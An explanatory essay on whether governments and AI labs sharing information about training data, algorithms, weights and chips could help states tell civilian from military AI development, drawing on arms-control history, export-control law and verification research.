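# Information sharing between AI labs and governments as a way to tell civilian from military AI development

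## Why states try to tell civilian AI from military AI

The data, algorithms and chips used to build a commercial AI model can also be used to build a military one, so a government watching a rival's AI industry often can't tell which kind it is developing. One proposal is for governments and AI labs (companies or institutes that develop large, general AI models) to share more information with one another about these inputs, so that a worried government could judge the purpose of a rival's AI development with less guesswork.

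Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, has troubled arms control for about a century. Rockets can carry satellites or warheads, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. AI can be unusually quick and cheap to convert from one use to the other.

### Foundation models and their inputs

The systems at issue are foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These are large AI models that a lab trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists three inputs to these models: data, algorithms and compute. Data are the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedures for training it. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips in large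 data centres. Electricity and skilled staff matter too, but Hickey includes them in these three because electricity runs the chips and staff work on all three.

Training has two main stages. The first, pre-training, is long and expensive. The model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of material, for instance by repeatedly predicting the next word of a sentence. What it learns is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to particular work and takes far less data and money.

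The difficulty arises in the second stage, fine-tuning. In one of Hickey's examples, a model learns a general ability to recognise objects during pre-training. Fine-tuning it on satellite and sensor data then lets it detect the movements of an adversary's missiles. Pre-training, the expensive stage, need not have been military at all. Similarly, a medical diagnosis model could be adapted for battlefield triage, and a customer-support model for sorting intelligence reports.

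### The security dilemma

No higher authority protects states, so each looks after its own safety. When one state arms itself for defence, its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they may think it is preparing to attack and arm in reply. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether taking territory is harder than holding it, and on whether states can tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that can't tell has reason to prepare for the worst, and two countries can spiral towards a war that neither wanted.

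Hickey thinks that with AI, an observer has to tell civilian from military uses before asking Jervis's question of whether a capability is offensive or defensive. If a government learns that its rival has bought a huge number of advanced chips, for example, those chips might serve a search engine, a drug company or a missile programme. Only in the last case is it useful to ask whether they serve offence or defence. Hickey also considers civilian and military AI easier to tell apart than offensive and defensive AI, "despite the challenges".

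### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every technology is dual-use, so the label isn't very informative. Armoured vehicles and enriched uranium are both dual-use, but they pose very different problems for treaty drafters. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces the label with two scales.

One of them is distinguishability, which is how easily an outside observer can tell whether a state is developing or using a technology for civilian or military purposes. It has four attributes.

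- *Physical properties.* A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no merchant ship carries. A microbe looks the same whoever grows it.
- *Development pathway.* Some military products need their own equipment and production methods. A nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, can share a road with a civilian one until the last step, when somebody builds the weapon.
- *Deployment patterns.* Where and how a state uses a thing can give its purpose away. A rocket standing for days on an open pad, waiting for good weather, makes a poor deterrent.
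- *Speed of conversion.* If turning a civilian stock into a military one takes years, a rival has years in which to notice.

A researcher weighs these criteria against one another without a formula and rates distinguishability "high" or "low". The ratings are therefore informed judgements, and a technology that scores well on deployment and badly on conversion could receive either rating. Low distinguishability creates what may be called the detection problem, in which the observer doesn't get enough information to tell permitted civilian work from military work. The observer can respond by spying more or by asking for access.

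The other scale, integration, is how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it from the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads. High integration makes it dangerous for a state to give inspectors access. For example, inspectors who visit a commercial drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also learn where the country could build drones in wartime, and perhaps how the power system in its best commercial product works. The disclosure problem is that information a state gives to reassure an observer also reveals military or commercial secrets.

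The two scales give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe applied them to 24 military technologies, from airships to cyber weapons. Several technologies changed character over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Prospects for agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Best; neither problem is severe | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
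| Low | Low | 6 | Modest; states need inspections but can tolerate them | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | 16 | Modest; states fear inspections but can often do without | Naval vessels |
| Low | High | 5 | Worst; a "dead zone" | Space technology after 1970 |

Nuclear inspections show why integration matters. An inspector can examine a civilian enrichment plant and learn very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors under the planned nuclear non-proliferation treaty would steal industrial secrets. But they also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. A state that isn't building weapons may therefore want inspections to reassure its rivals.

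Navies and merchant fleets relied on ships for everything they did, so foreign inspectors in the shipyards would have learned far too much. But intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction, and the great naval powers agreed to limits on warships in 1922 and 1930 without any inspections.

In the dead zone, neither escape is available. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use it as an anti-satellite weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this. They had offered a declaration, a statement about purpose that nobody had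 yet checked. They lacked verification, which means checking a declaration without relying on the word of the party that made it.

The evidence for the four-way scheme is limited, and the top row of the table rests on only two cases. Vaynman and Volpe also claim only that technology matters when everything else is equal, and in diplomacy it never is. Their study has a further gap for AI because it left out components and means of production, on the grounds that these are not weapons in themselves. In a quick illustrative coding, they rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration. They add that nobody has seriously tried to limit such things, so the lack of treaties proves little.

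After the First World War, Allied inspectors looked at inputs to make sure that some 7,000 German factories weren't producing arms. Their instructions were to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery built for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels. Many machines could do both jobs, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work, so the inspectors had to keep coming back, often unannounced. Germany tolerated the inspections because it had lost the war, and no present-day AI power is in that position.

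### What happened with rockets

Long-range rockets went from low to high distinguishability while their integration stayed low, so the case nearly isolates the effect of distinguishability. Until the mid-1960s, a space launcher and a long-range missile were often the same machine with a different payload. A modified R-7 missile put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and converted Atlas missiles carried the first American astronauts to orbit the Earth.

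In December 1962, US intelligence agencies reported in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that they had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme. But because Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, as the agencies also warned, observing the sites didn't settle what the rockets were for.

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both superpowers freeze their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Space boosters, a dual-use technology, were an obvious loophole, since a country could stockpile them as launchers and later convert them into missiles. According to Vaynman and Volpe's reconstruction from archival memoranda, the plan set no limit on booster production but required each side to share extensive information about it. Each side would declare its factories for missiles and for space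 boosters, give notice of its booster production plans and of every launch, let observers inspect the vehicle beforehand, and explain how it intended to use each booster.

The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, a minister said on 28 July that the Americans had supplied more details in Geneva earlier that month and that the Russians still refused.

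The US government was also undecided on four issues, according to the State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting on the June 1964 verification paper: the controls on launchers, the limits on research and prototype testing, the definition of the anti-missile systems that the freeze would cover, and whether aerial surveillance was needed alongside spot inspections. In July the US arms control agency noted that inspections to verify a ban on re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, might give away American secrets. Officials concluded privately that inspecting re-entry vehicle plants was not in the country's interest. The 1964 talks might well have failed even if civilian and military rockets had been easy to tell apart, because the Soviets were behind in missiles, expected to catch up, and did not want to freeze the gap.

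Space rockets and missiles then grew less alike. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier payloads. They kept using liquid fuel, which crews loaded at the pad, and they flew from well-known sites full of gantries and support vehicles. Missiles went into hardened silos in remote places or onto mobile launchers, and they increasingly used solid fuel, which can be stored in the rocket ready for launch. By 1971 analysts preparing a new intelligence estimate could tell the two apart without much difficulty. They cited the physical differences and separate lines of development, and Vaynman and Volpe stress that better spy satellites contributed little. In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on intercontinental missiles. Later treaties did include inspections of particular weapons but never required access to civilian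 rocket factories.

The success of the 1970s has other possible explanations. The two arsenals were now roughly equal, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened everyone, and satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that all this made a deal more attractive, but argue that it doesn't explain why the quarrel about civilian launchers dropped out of the negotiations. That seems right, though a single case can't show how much distinguishability contributed to the result.

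Missiles and satellite launchers diverged because militaries moved missiles into silos and onto trucks so that they could survive an attack and fire at short notice. On this account, neither side did this to reassure the other, and it made the two easier to tell apart only as a by-product. The distinction may not last, since China and Iran have used mobile launchers for satellites, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuelled satellite launcher.

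### Hickey's proposal

Hickey takes over the two scales and applies them to foundation models, which score high on integration and generally low on distinguishability. The "GPT dilemma" of the title (the initials fit both "general-purpose technology" and OpenAI's own models) is that every state will want such models for its economy, and the same models will strengthen its armed forces. Where Vaynman and Volpe give a technology one rating for each period, Hickey follows AI through its development and rates the parts separately. Military hardware that carries a model comes out high. The inputs come out lowest:

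| Input | Distinguishability | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Low | "Information sharing between AI labs and between governments" |
| Algorithms | Very low | The same |
| Compute | Low to medium | Tracking compute, monitoring systems, separate development paths for hardware |

Hickey rates data slightly above algorithms because a fine-tuning set can reveal the task it serves, and rates compute highest because chips are physical objects that someone can trace. Hickey gives arguments for these ratings but no scoring procedure, so they are one informed writer's opinion as of July 2024. Hickey also observes that inputs are the hardest thing to classify as civilian or military, but the least threatening, because a stock of chips is still several steps from being a weapon. An observer who waits for the weapon can judge its purpose more easily but has less time to respond.

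Hickey's policy for data and algorithms amounts to eight words in a table. Hickey hardly says which facts about a dataset a lab would share, who would receive them, or who would check them. In discussing inputs, Hickey mentions that inspecting fine-tuning data would reveal more about a developer than inspecting pre-training data, but doesn't say who would do the inspecting. Hickey also calls algorithms an unlikely candidate for improving distinguishability, yet lists information sharing as the policy for them.

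The paper's longer discussion of information sharing is mostly about the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Sharing these results is attractive because anyone can run evaluations on a publicly available model, and the results generally don't expose how the lab built it. Hickey proposes that allies exchange results first, and that the United States and China begin with less sensitive subjects. Sharing results for military models is harder, because a state whose model can track mobile nuclear launchers will probably keep that secret.

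But a test score measures what a model can do, and the observer wants to know what it is for. A model that is good at counting vehicles in satellite pictures might belong to a retailer studying car parks or to an air force. Hickey's own argument is that the more general a model becomes, the less an observer can infer about its use from its abilities. Proof that a rival's civilian model is very capable could alarm a government as easily as reassure it. Facts about inputs, such as the model's fine-tuning data, are at least relevant to its purpose.

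### Making AI work different, or explaining it better

Hickey files several remedies under improving distinguishability, and they do two separate jobs.

Some proposals would change the work itself so that civilian and military versions differ. For instance, states could steer military models towards narrow tasks. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system whose narrow machine-learning models handle short- and medium-range missiles and would do badly at much else. Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009. Hickey says he did so because it would be of little use against Russian missiles. Because the system was narrow, the United States could signal that it was meant to defend against Iran. A general model that could extend its predictions to longer-range missiles would make that signal less clear.

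Rockets became more specialised, whereas AI labs are building more general models, and much of a model's commercial value comes from its generality. Hickey recognises this and considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on the models.

The other approach is to give the observer more information without changing how alike the civilian and military models are. The foreign government learns things it couldn't see for itself, such as the contents of a fine-tuning dataset or the customer behind a block of computing time. Information sharing about inputs, taken literally, is an example of this approach. It resembles the booster declarations of 1964 more than the silos of 1971, and it has the same difficulties as the declarations. The observer needs a reason to believe what it is told, and the state supplying the information has to be able to tolerate the loss of secrecy. Vaynman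 and Volpe, who expect AI to fall in the dead zone, doubt that states will accept that loss.

A lab could change how it works in a way that also makes its reports easier to check. If it kept all its military fine-tuning in one separate facility, for example, its reports about its other facilities would be easier to verify. Those reports would still have to reach the government that needs them. The wording in Hickey's table covers exchanges between labs and exchanges between governments, but not exchanges between a lab and its own government. Without that step, a government may have little information about a private company's training data to pass on.

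## What training data reveal about a developer's purpose

A lab could describe its training data to its own government, which could then pass the description to a foreign government. How much the foreign government could learn about the lab's purpose would depend on when in training the lab used the data. Later-stage data generally reveal more about purpose than earlier data, but they are also easier to replace and harder for an outsider to see.

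### Pre-training data

A language model's pre-training corpus is largely text from the public internet. Nearly every lab wants this text, whatever it plans to do with the model, so a government learns very little about a rival's purpose from knowing that the rival has it.

The civilian origin of training data reveals little about a developer's purpose either. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes three kinds of civilian data that armed forces use: data about the civilian world in general, such as weather, terrain and infrastructure; data about soldiers from civilian sources, such as their social media posts; and personal data about civilians, such as intercepted mobile phone traffic. The American company Clearview AI, for example, originally sold facial recognition to the police. It reportedly trained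 its system on more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. In 2022, according to press reports, it gave the system to Ukraine's armed forces, who used it to identify the dead, refugees and Russian soldiers. An inspector who had checked those images beforehand would have found ordinary people's photographs.

A lab might try to reassure others by leaving military material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach when they removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of several language models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pre-training.

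Such protection can still be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that analyse proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving those proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance, at a cost of about 80 dollars of computing time for the largest model. Neither group studied military data, but the same could easily happen there. A gap in the pre-training corpus shows what a model can't do yet, and anyone who holds the missing data may be able to add that ability by fine-tuning.

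### Fine-tuning data

Hickey argues that fine-tuning data reveal more about the developer than pre-training data do, because pre-training data are usually far larger and more general, while someone has to pick fine-tuning data for a particular job. Kolja Brockmann made a similar point in a 2026 analysis of when export controls apply to AI, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Raw data usually need sorting and labelling before a model can learn a particular task from them, and this work puts increasing "intentionality" into the dataset. For example, a forestry company could use a satellite picture of a forest road, but it is much less likely to want one in which someone has outlined and labelled a missile launcher.

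Arms manufacturers often label their own data or commission someone to do it, which according to Brockmann makes those datasets easier to classify. But a general dataset that anyone can buy may also be used in a weapon system, and its labels would not reveal that use.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail the conversion of a general-purpose language model for military use. The team came from two South Korean universities and Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company that provided 96% of the project's support. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download. They trained it first on public American military publications, which came to about 107 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) after cleaning, and then on 255,000 questions and answers about military doctrine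 and defence news.

The resulting model scored 86% on the team's own multiple-choice test of defence knowledge, against 77% for Alibaba's finished version of the same model. Their averages on general tests were close, at 64.7 and 63.5 respectively. Someone who tested only the new model's general abilities would have had no reason to suspect it was a defence model.

The training took about 166 chip-hours, or roughly three days with two or three chips running at once. That fits Hickey's point that converting a civilian model takes few resources, and three days gives a rival almost no time to notice. However, the figure excludes data preparation and any failed attempts, and the resulting model answers questions about doctrine. Making a model that could guide a missile would take a good deal more.

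A foreign observer would have seen the American field manuals in the team's data as a strong hint of a military purpose, but a university or a newspaper might train a model on the same manuals. Hanwha's share of the funding is better evidence of a military interest than anything in the corpus. Export licensing might not have flagged the data at all, since controls generally exempt information in the public domain.

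The way the team mixed its data also affects how many examples an inspector needs to check. In the first round of question-and-answer training, the team combined the 255,000 defence examples with 939,000 general ones so that the model would keep its general skills. About one example in five was military, so an inspector who drew 20 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one military example. If only one in a thousand were military, the inspector would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. These odds assume that the inspector chooses the examples, since a developer who chose them could easily pick 20 harmless ones.

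The inspector would also have to ask about every stage of training. Park and colleagues trained on the 107 million tokens in a stage they call "continual pretraining", after the original pre-training and before what they call fine-tuning. A declaration that covered only Alibaba's pre-training and the team's fine-tuning could therefore omit the field manuals without containing a false statement.

### Synthetic data

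A language model wrote all 255,000 of the defence questions and answers in that project. Military developers have a particular reason to want such synthetic data, which are generated by a machine rather than collected. CIGI explains that real military data are scarce, scattered among different services and companies, and often secret. Synthetic data can fill the gap, but they may reproduce the real world badly and make a model worse.

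In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) at the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI had released for download, on 1.6 million synthetic records. One language model summarised each military document, and another wrote questions and answers from parts of it. A third model checked the questions and answers, repairing some and discarding the worst.

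Synthetic data can be more informative than collected data if the observer also gets the instructions that produced them. Park and colleagues had their generator sort source texts into eight tasks, such as explaining the role of a military asset or interpreting the strategic implications of a deployment. An inspector could tell roughly what the model was for from that list, without opening any of the 255,000 records.

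An observer who can't see the instructions used to generate synthetic data probably learns less from it than from collected data. A generated record doesn't have to name its source document, and a developer could have a model rewrite military texts in neutral language. An air force could generate pictures of missile launchers instead of photographing them, which would leave no trail of reconnaissance flights or satellite image purchases. The developer could delete the pictures after training and regenerate them when needed. A declaration that listed only the datasets a lab had acquired would omit the data it had generated.

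Synthetic data are therefore likely to make lists of training data less informative overall, because a developer can easily withhold a few pages of instructions. The evidence so far comes from teams that chose to publish their methods, which a secret programme wouldn't do. Even among these teams, FitzGerald and colleagues keep their military test questions hidden for national security reasons. They offer audits only to American military personnel and civil servants, so a foreign government would have to trust their reported results.

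### Reinforcement-learning tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring system can reveal a lot about a developer's purpose, because it has to reward what the developer wants.

There is little public evidence about military data of this kind. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), a preprint, describes 12,340 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two strategic plans, based on their quality and how well they followed military doctrine. A second model learned to imitate those judgements and then graded the strategy model's plans. The preprint makes large claims, including that 47 senior officers helped with an earlier stage of the training, so it's safest to treat it as an illustration of what such data could look like. A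 foreign observer who found comparisons like these would struggle to explain them as civilian work.

Other tasks would be much more ambiguous. Hickey points out that military strategy requires long-term planning, which businesses also want from their models. A simulation that rewards a model for rerouting supplies when a port closes might come from a shipping company or an army. If the scoring system rewards only speed and low cost, an inspector could read all of it without being able to tell which.

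### Documents supplied when the model runs

A model can also use documents outside its training data. Often, software searches a collection of files for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. EdgeRunner's product does this with files that the user selects. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied this way. So even a complete list of training data can omit the material that makes a model useful to an army.

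The documents that a system searches would be the best evidence of its purpose. A system that searches today's intelligence reports, for example, is plainly doing intelligence work. But the customer holds these documents and can replace them in minutes, and the lab may never see them, in which case it can't declare them. FitzGerald and colleagues designed their model to run on devices with no network connection, partly because the military can't send classified data over public networks.

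### How far the evidence should move an observer

Bayes' rule can quantify these differences. The observer first estimates the odds that a project has a military purpose, meaning the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the purpose is military divided by the probability of seeing it if the purpose is civilian. The observer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

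The figures in this example are invented. The observer starts with a 20% probability that the developer's purpose is military, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each row after the first starts again from these odds.

| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance of military purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The model learned from a general web corpus | 1.1 | 0.275 | About 22% |
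| The fine-tuning data include labelled missile launchers | 20 | 5 | About 83% |
| A full list of the data contains only civilian-looking sets | 0.5 | 0.125 | About 11% |
| The same list, but it may be incomplete | 0.9 | 0.225 | About 18% |

The web corpus reveals very little about the developer's purpose because civilian and military developers would both use one. The labelled pictures of launchers strongly suggest a military purpose but don't prove it, since researchers who monitor arms control might want the same pictures. If the observer knew that the developer did such research, the ratio would be much lower than 20.

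The two rows about civilian-looking lists differ only in whether the observer can rely on the list being complete. If every civilian developer has a civilian-looking list, and half of military developers do too, perhaps because they plan to convert the model later, the ratio is 0.5. If developers can leave datasets out, and four in five of the remaining military developers would remove the revealing datasets, then 90% of military developers would present a civilian-looking list and the ratio would rise to 0.9. If all of them would remove the revealing datasets, the ratio would be 1 and a civilian-looking list would provide no evidence of a developer's purpose.

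Voluntary declarations will mostly produce this weak kind of evidence. A developer with a secret missile-tracking project won't declare its labelled launcher data, so an observer would usually have to learn about it from a spy, a leak or an inspection. A cooperative developer can offer a list of data that looks civilian, but most of the list's value depends on showing that nothing is missing. Cryptographic checks on data, covered in a later section, are one attempt to show this. Some laws now require summaries of training data, but these don't by themselves prove completeness.

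The result also depends on the starting estimate. A more suspicious government that started at 60% would lower its estimate to about 43% after seeing a complete list, but only to about 57% if the list might be incomplete. The governments that most need reassurance would therefore still be worried after seeing the list.

### Personal data and separate military models

So far the example has treated a civilian-looking dataset as mild evidence of a civilian purpose. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) give a reason to doubt that such data are harmless. They argue that the debate about dangerous AI has concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected armed forces' existing use of AI to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets.

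Commercial foundation models often learn from personal information that companies have scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Companies collect much of this information to target advertisements and tune search results, but it can also be used to identify and follow people. Khlaaf and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model by querying it, and that no method reliably prevents this. A model can therefore carry personal data across a border even where the law forbids selling that data. They point out that a 2024 US executive order restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to certain countries but didn't cover models trained on such data.

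Their evidence that personal data inside foundation models already help armies is too thin to support their argument. Their main examples are Lavender and two other Israeli targeting systems, but they acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. Lavender reportedly used data from WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has disputed this, and CIGI says that nobody can independently verify either account. In another example, a facial recognition service finds web pages about a person, and a foundation model reads them to work out the person's name and job. That model received the personal data when it ran, so removing personal data from its training data would have made little difference.

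Even so, the argument exposes a weakness in data declarations. A lab with no military customers or plans might truthfully list public photographs, street maps and social media posts. The list may be good evidence of the lab's purpose, but it provides very little information about whether an army could use the finished model to find people. In the invented example, a complete list reduced the chance of military purpose to 11%, but that should hardly reassure a foreign government that worries about what the model could do.

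It seems better for observers to ask how specialised training data are than to treat all personal data as military. Under that rule, almost every commercial model would count as military, and data would no longer help distinguish civilian from military development. Holiday photographs might help an army a little, but a set of labelled images of missile launchers is hard to explain unless the developer has some interest in missiles. Data declarations can help observers notice such specialisation, but they can't show that a general model has no military use.

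Khlaaf and colleagues suggest it may be necessary to insulate military models, and personal data, from commercial foundation models. They worry that an enemy could plant harmful examples in the web data used to train commercial models, and that armies can't trace where all the data came from or who labelled it. Their aim is to address these risks, not to reassure foreign governments. They therefore want governments to assess whether it is feasible to build military models without commercial foundation models. They concede that separate models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data through their answers.

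Separation could nevertheless help an observer, much as moving missiles into silos made them easier to tell from space rockets. If an army trained its own models on its own data, a civilian lab's list of datasets would be better evidence that the lab's work was civilian. But the army would have to train those models from scratch, which is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 550 billion tokens, and they weren't trying to match the best models of the same size. Park and colleagues' defence corpus was about one five-thousandth as large, because they started from a model Alibaba had already trained. A list of datasets also can't show whether an army secretly started from a civilian model's weights.

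## What algorithms, model weights and computing power reveal

A foreign government that can't judge a lab's purpose from its training data could ask about the other inputs. The lab could describe its algorithms, let somebody test its model, or report where its chips are and what they are running. Most of this technical information reveals how much AI work a lab does and how well, but very little about whom the work is for. Ordinary business records, such as customer lists, often reveal more about that.

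### Algorithms

The word "algorithm" can refer to several parts of an AI system, and a military version would differ more in some parts than in others.

The architecture is the basic design of the model, including how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect. A military model can have exactly the same architecture as a civilian one. The South Korean defence model, for example, kept the design of the Alibaba model that Park and colleagues started from. SIPRI notes that developers usually publish basic learning algorithms, since they are building blocks of any AI system. An observer who learns that a rival uses a standard architecture therefore learns almost nothing about the model's purpose.

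The training recipe specifies how to train the model, including the order of the stages and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Labs guard these details because they give a competitive edge. But a technique that makes training cheaper will help both a chatbot and a targeting system. The most revealing part of a recipe would probably be the names of the datasets, which are information about data rather than algorithms.

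The reward specification is the set of scoring rules for reinforcement learning. An inspector would want to see these rules because the procedure that turns scores into new weights can be the same for any purpose. But rules that reward only general aims, such as speed, would still leave it unclear whether the model was for civilian or military use.

A military version is most likely to look different in the surrounding software, which connects the model to users, documents and other machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A civilian drone operator, such as a parcel company, has no use for the second function. Hickey rates system software "medium" for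 distinguishability, compared with "very low" for algorithms. However, a customer or contractor may write this software after the lab has delivered its model, so the lab would have nothing to declare. Some military uses also need no special software. Hickey points out that armed forces could use a customer-service chatbot for psychological operations.

Hickey doubts that algorithms can help an observer but still recommends sharing information about them. Hickey's reasons for doubt are that experts already know the general principles, labs keep the details secret, and the weights, which Hickey counts as part of the algorithms, fit into files small enough to move without easy detection. Secrecy and small files explain why sharing would hurt labs and be hard to check, but the details could still be informative if a lab shared them. A better argument against sharing architectures and recipes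 is that civilian and military developers can use the same ones. The recommendation makes more sense for scoring rules and connecting software, but Hickey doesn't separate these from the rest.

### Weights

An inspector who could read a model's weights would have excellent evidence of any military fine-tuning. Unfortunately, nobody can yet read them that well.

Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from the outside but had different warhead arrangements, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break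 models down into parts people can understand, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Inspectors using the neutron test also had an easier task. Negotiators had already agreed which missile to ban, so the inspectors only had to decide which of two known objects was in front of them. There is no agreed list of banned AI models to compare a set of weights with.

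An inspector could run the model and test it instead, but the results would show its abilities rather than its purpose. Testing the model on the inspector's own computers would also require a copy of the weights, which would let the inspector's government use the model. The weights are therefore among the riskiest things a lab could share.

Model weights are also easy to copy. The model that Park and colleagues started from has eight billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. A lab could declare where it keeps its weights, but an inspector could hardly confirm that nobody had taken a copy to an army base.

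### How export-control law classifies AI

Officials already have to decide whether code, data and models count as military, because companies need licences to export some of them. Brockmann explains the criteria in an analysis for SIPRI. They come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

Export control lists describe particular items, often by their technical performance. Suppose a list includes a certain kind of missile seeker, the part that steers a missile towards its target, and a company wants to export AI for it. The controls cover software if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of the seeker. They cover technical information, which could include algorithms, training data and trained models, if it is "required" for the seeker to reach the listed performance.

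These controls usually don't cover a basic learning algorithm, even when they cover the finished model, because the algorithm has many other uses. They might well cover thousands of labelled infrared pictures of tanks, but they probably wouldn't cover a general image-recognition model that the company sells to anyone, even if a customer put it in the seeker. They also generally exempt public information and basic scientific research.

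"Catch-all" controls on unlisted software and information depend on how the recipient will use the export. They apply if it is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

The test is useful to a licensing officer, who can ask the exporter which weapon the software is for and who is buying it. A foreign observer usually lacks those facts. The test classifies an algorithm by its connection to a known weapon or user, so it can't reveal a weapon or user that the observer doesn't already know about.

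The test also has practical weaknesses. Some states interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others. Companies usually transfer AI electronically, so customs officers can't see the transfers, and some exporters don't realise that the controls apply to them. There is no agreement about which military uses of AI deserve the strictest treatment. *Double-edged tech*, a brief published in about 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that the main multilateral control lists did not explicitly name advanced AI. In 2026 Brockmann was still suggesting that states add entries for particular technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make models easier to classify.

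The largest gap for a rival government may be that these laws cover only exports. A lab that supplies its own country's army at home generally needs no export licence, so licensing records would omit the work the rival most wants to know about.

### Where the chips are

Hickey argues that anyone monitoring computing power needs to find out where the chips are, whether they are used for foundation models, whether they are used to train models or run them, and whether the purpose is civilian or military.

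Hickey compares chips with uranium, which inspectors can trace through a country's nuclear industry. The most advanced chips come from factories that use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it sells them to few customers under export controls. An observer could use inspections and satellite images to trace the machines to the factories and the chips from there to the data centres.

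Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also think that chips are the easiest input to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. They add that declaring chips would be less risky for owners than declaring what the chips are doing, which would involve their weights and algorithms. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar danger.

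A declared list of chips can still be incomplete. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could let some chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and plausibly deny it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cautiously assume that developers will be able to train a large model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

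Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 17,000 times what Park and colleagues needed to turn a general model into a defence model. Tracking chips at that scale could reveal the pre-training of a new foundation model, which might have civilian or military users, but would probably miss the much smaller job of adapting the model for an army.

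### What the chips are doing

Hickey suggests that buying many advanced chips and hiring suitable staff may together indicate that a state is developing foundation models. Training the most advanced models also uses a lot of power and water and produces a lot of heat, which satellites and other sensors might detect. But Hickey expects large data centres to keep doing most of the work of running models too, so a data centre that shows these signs could be training a new model or answering the public's questions.

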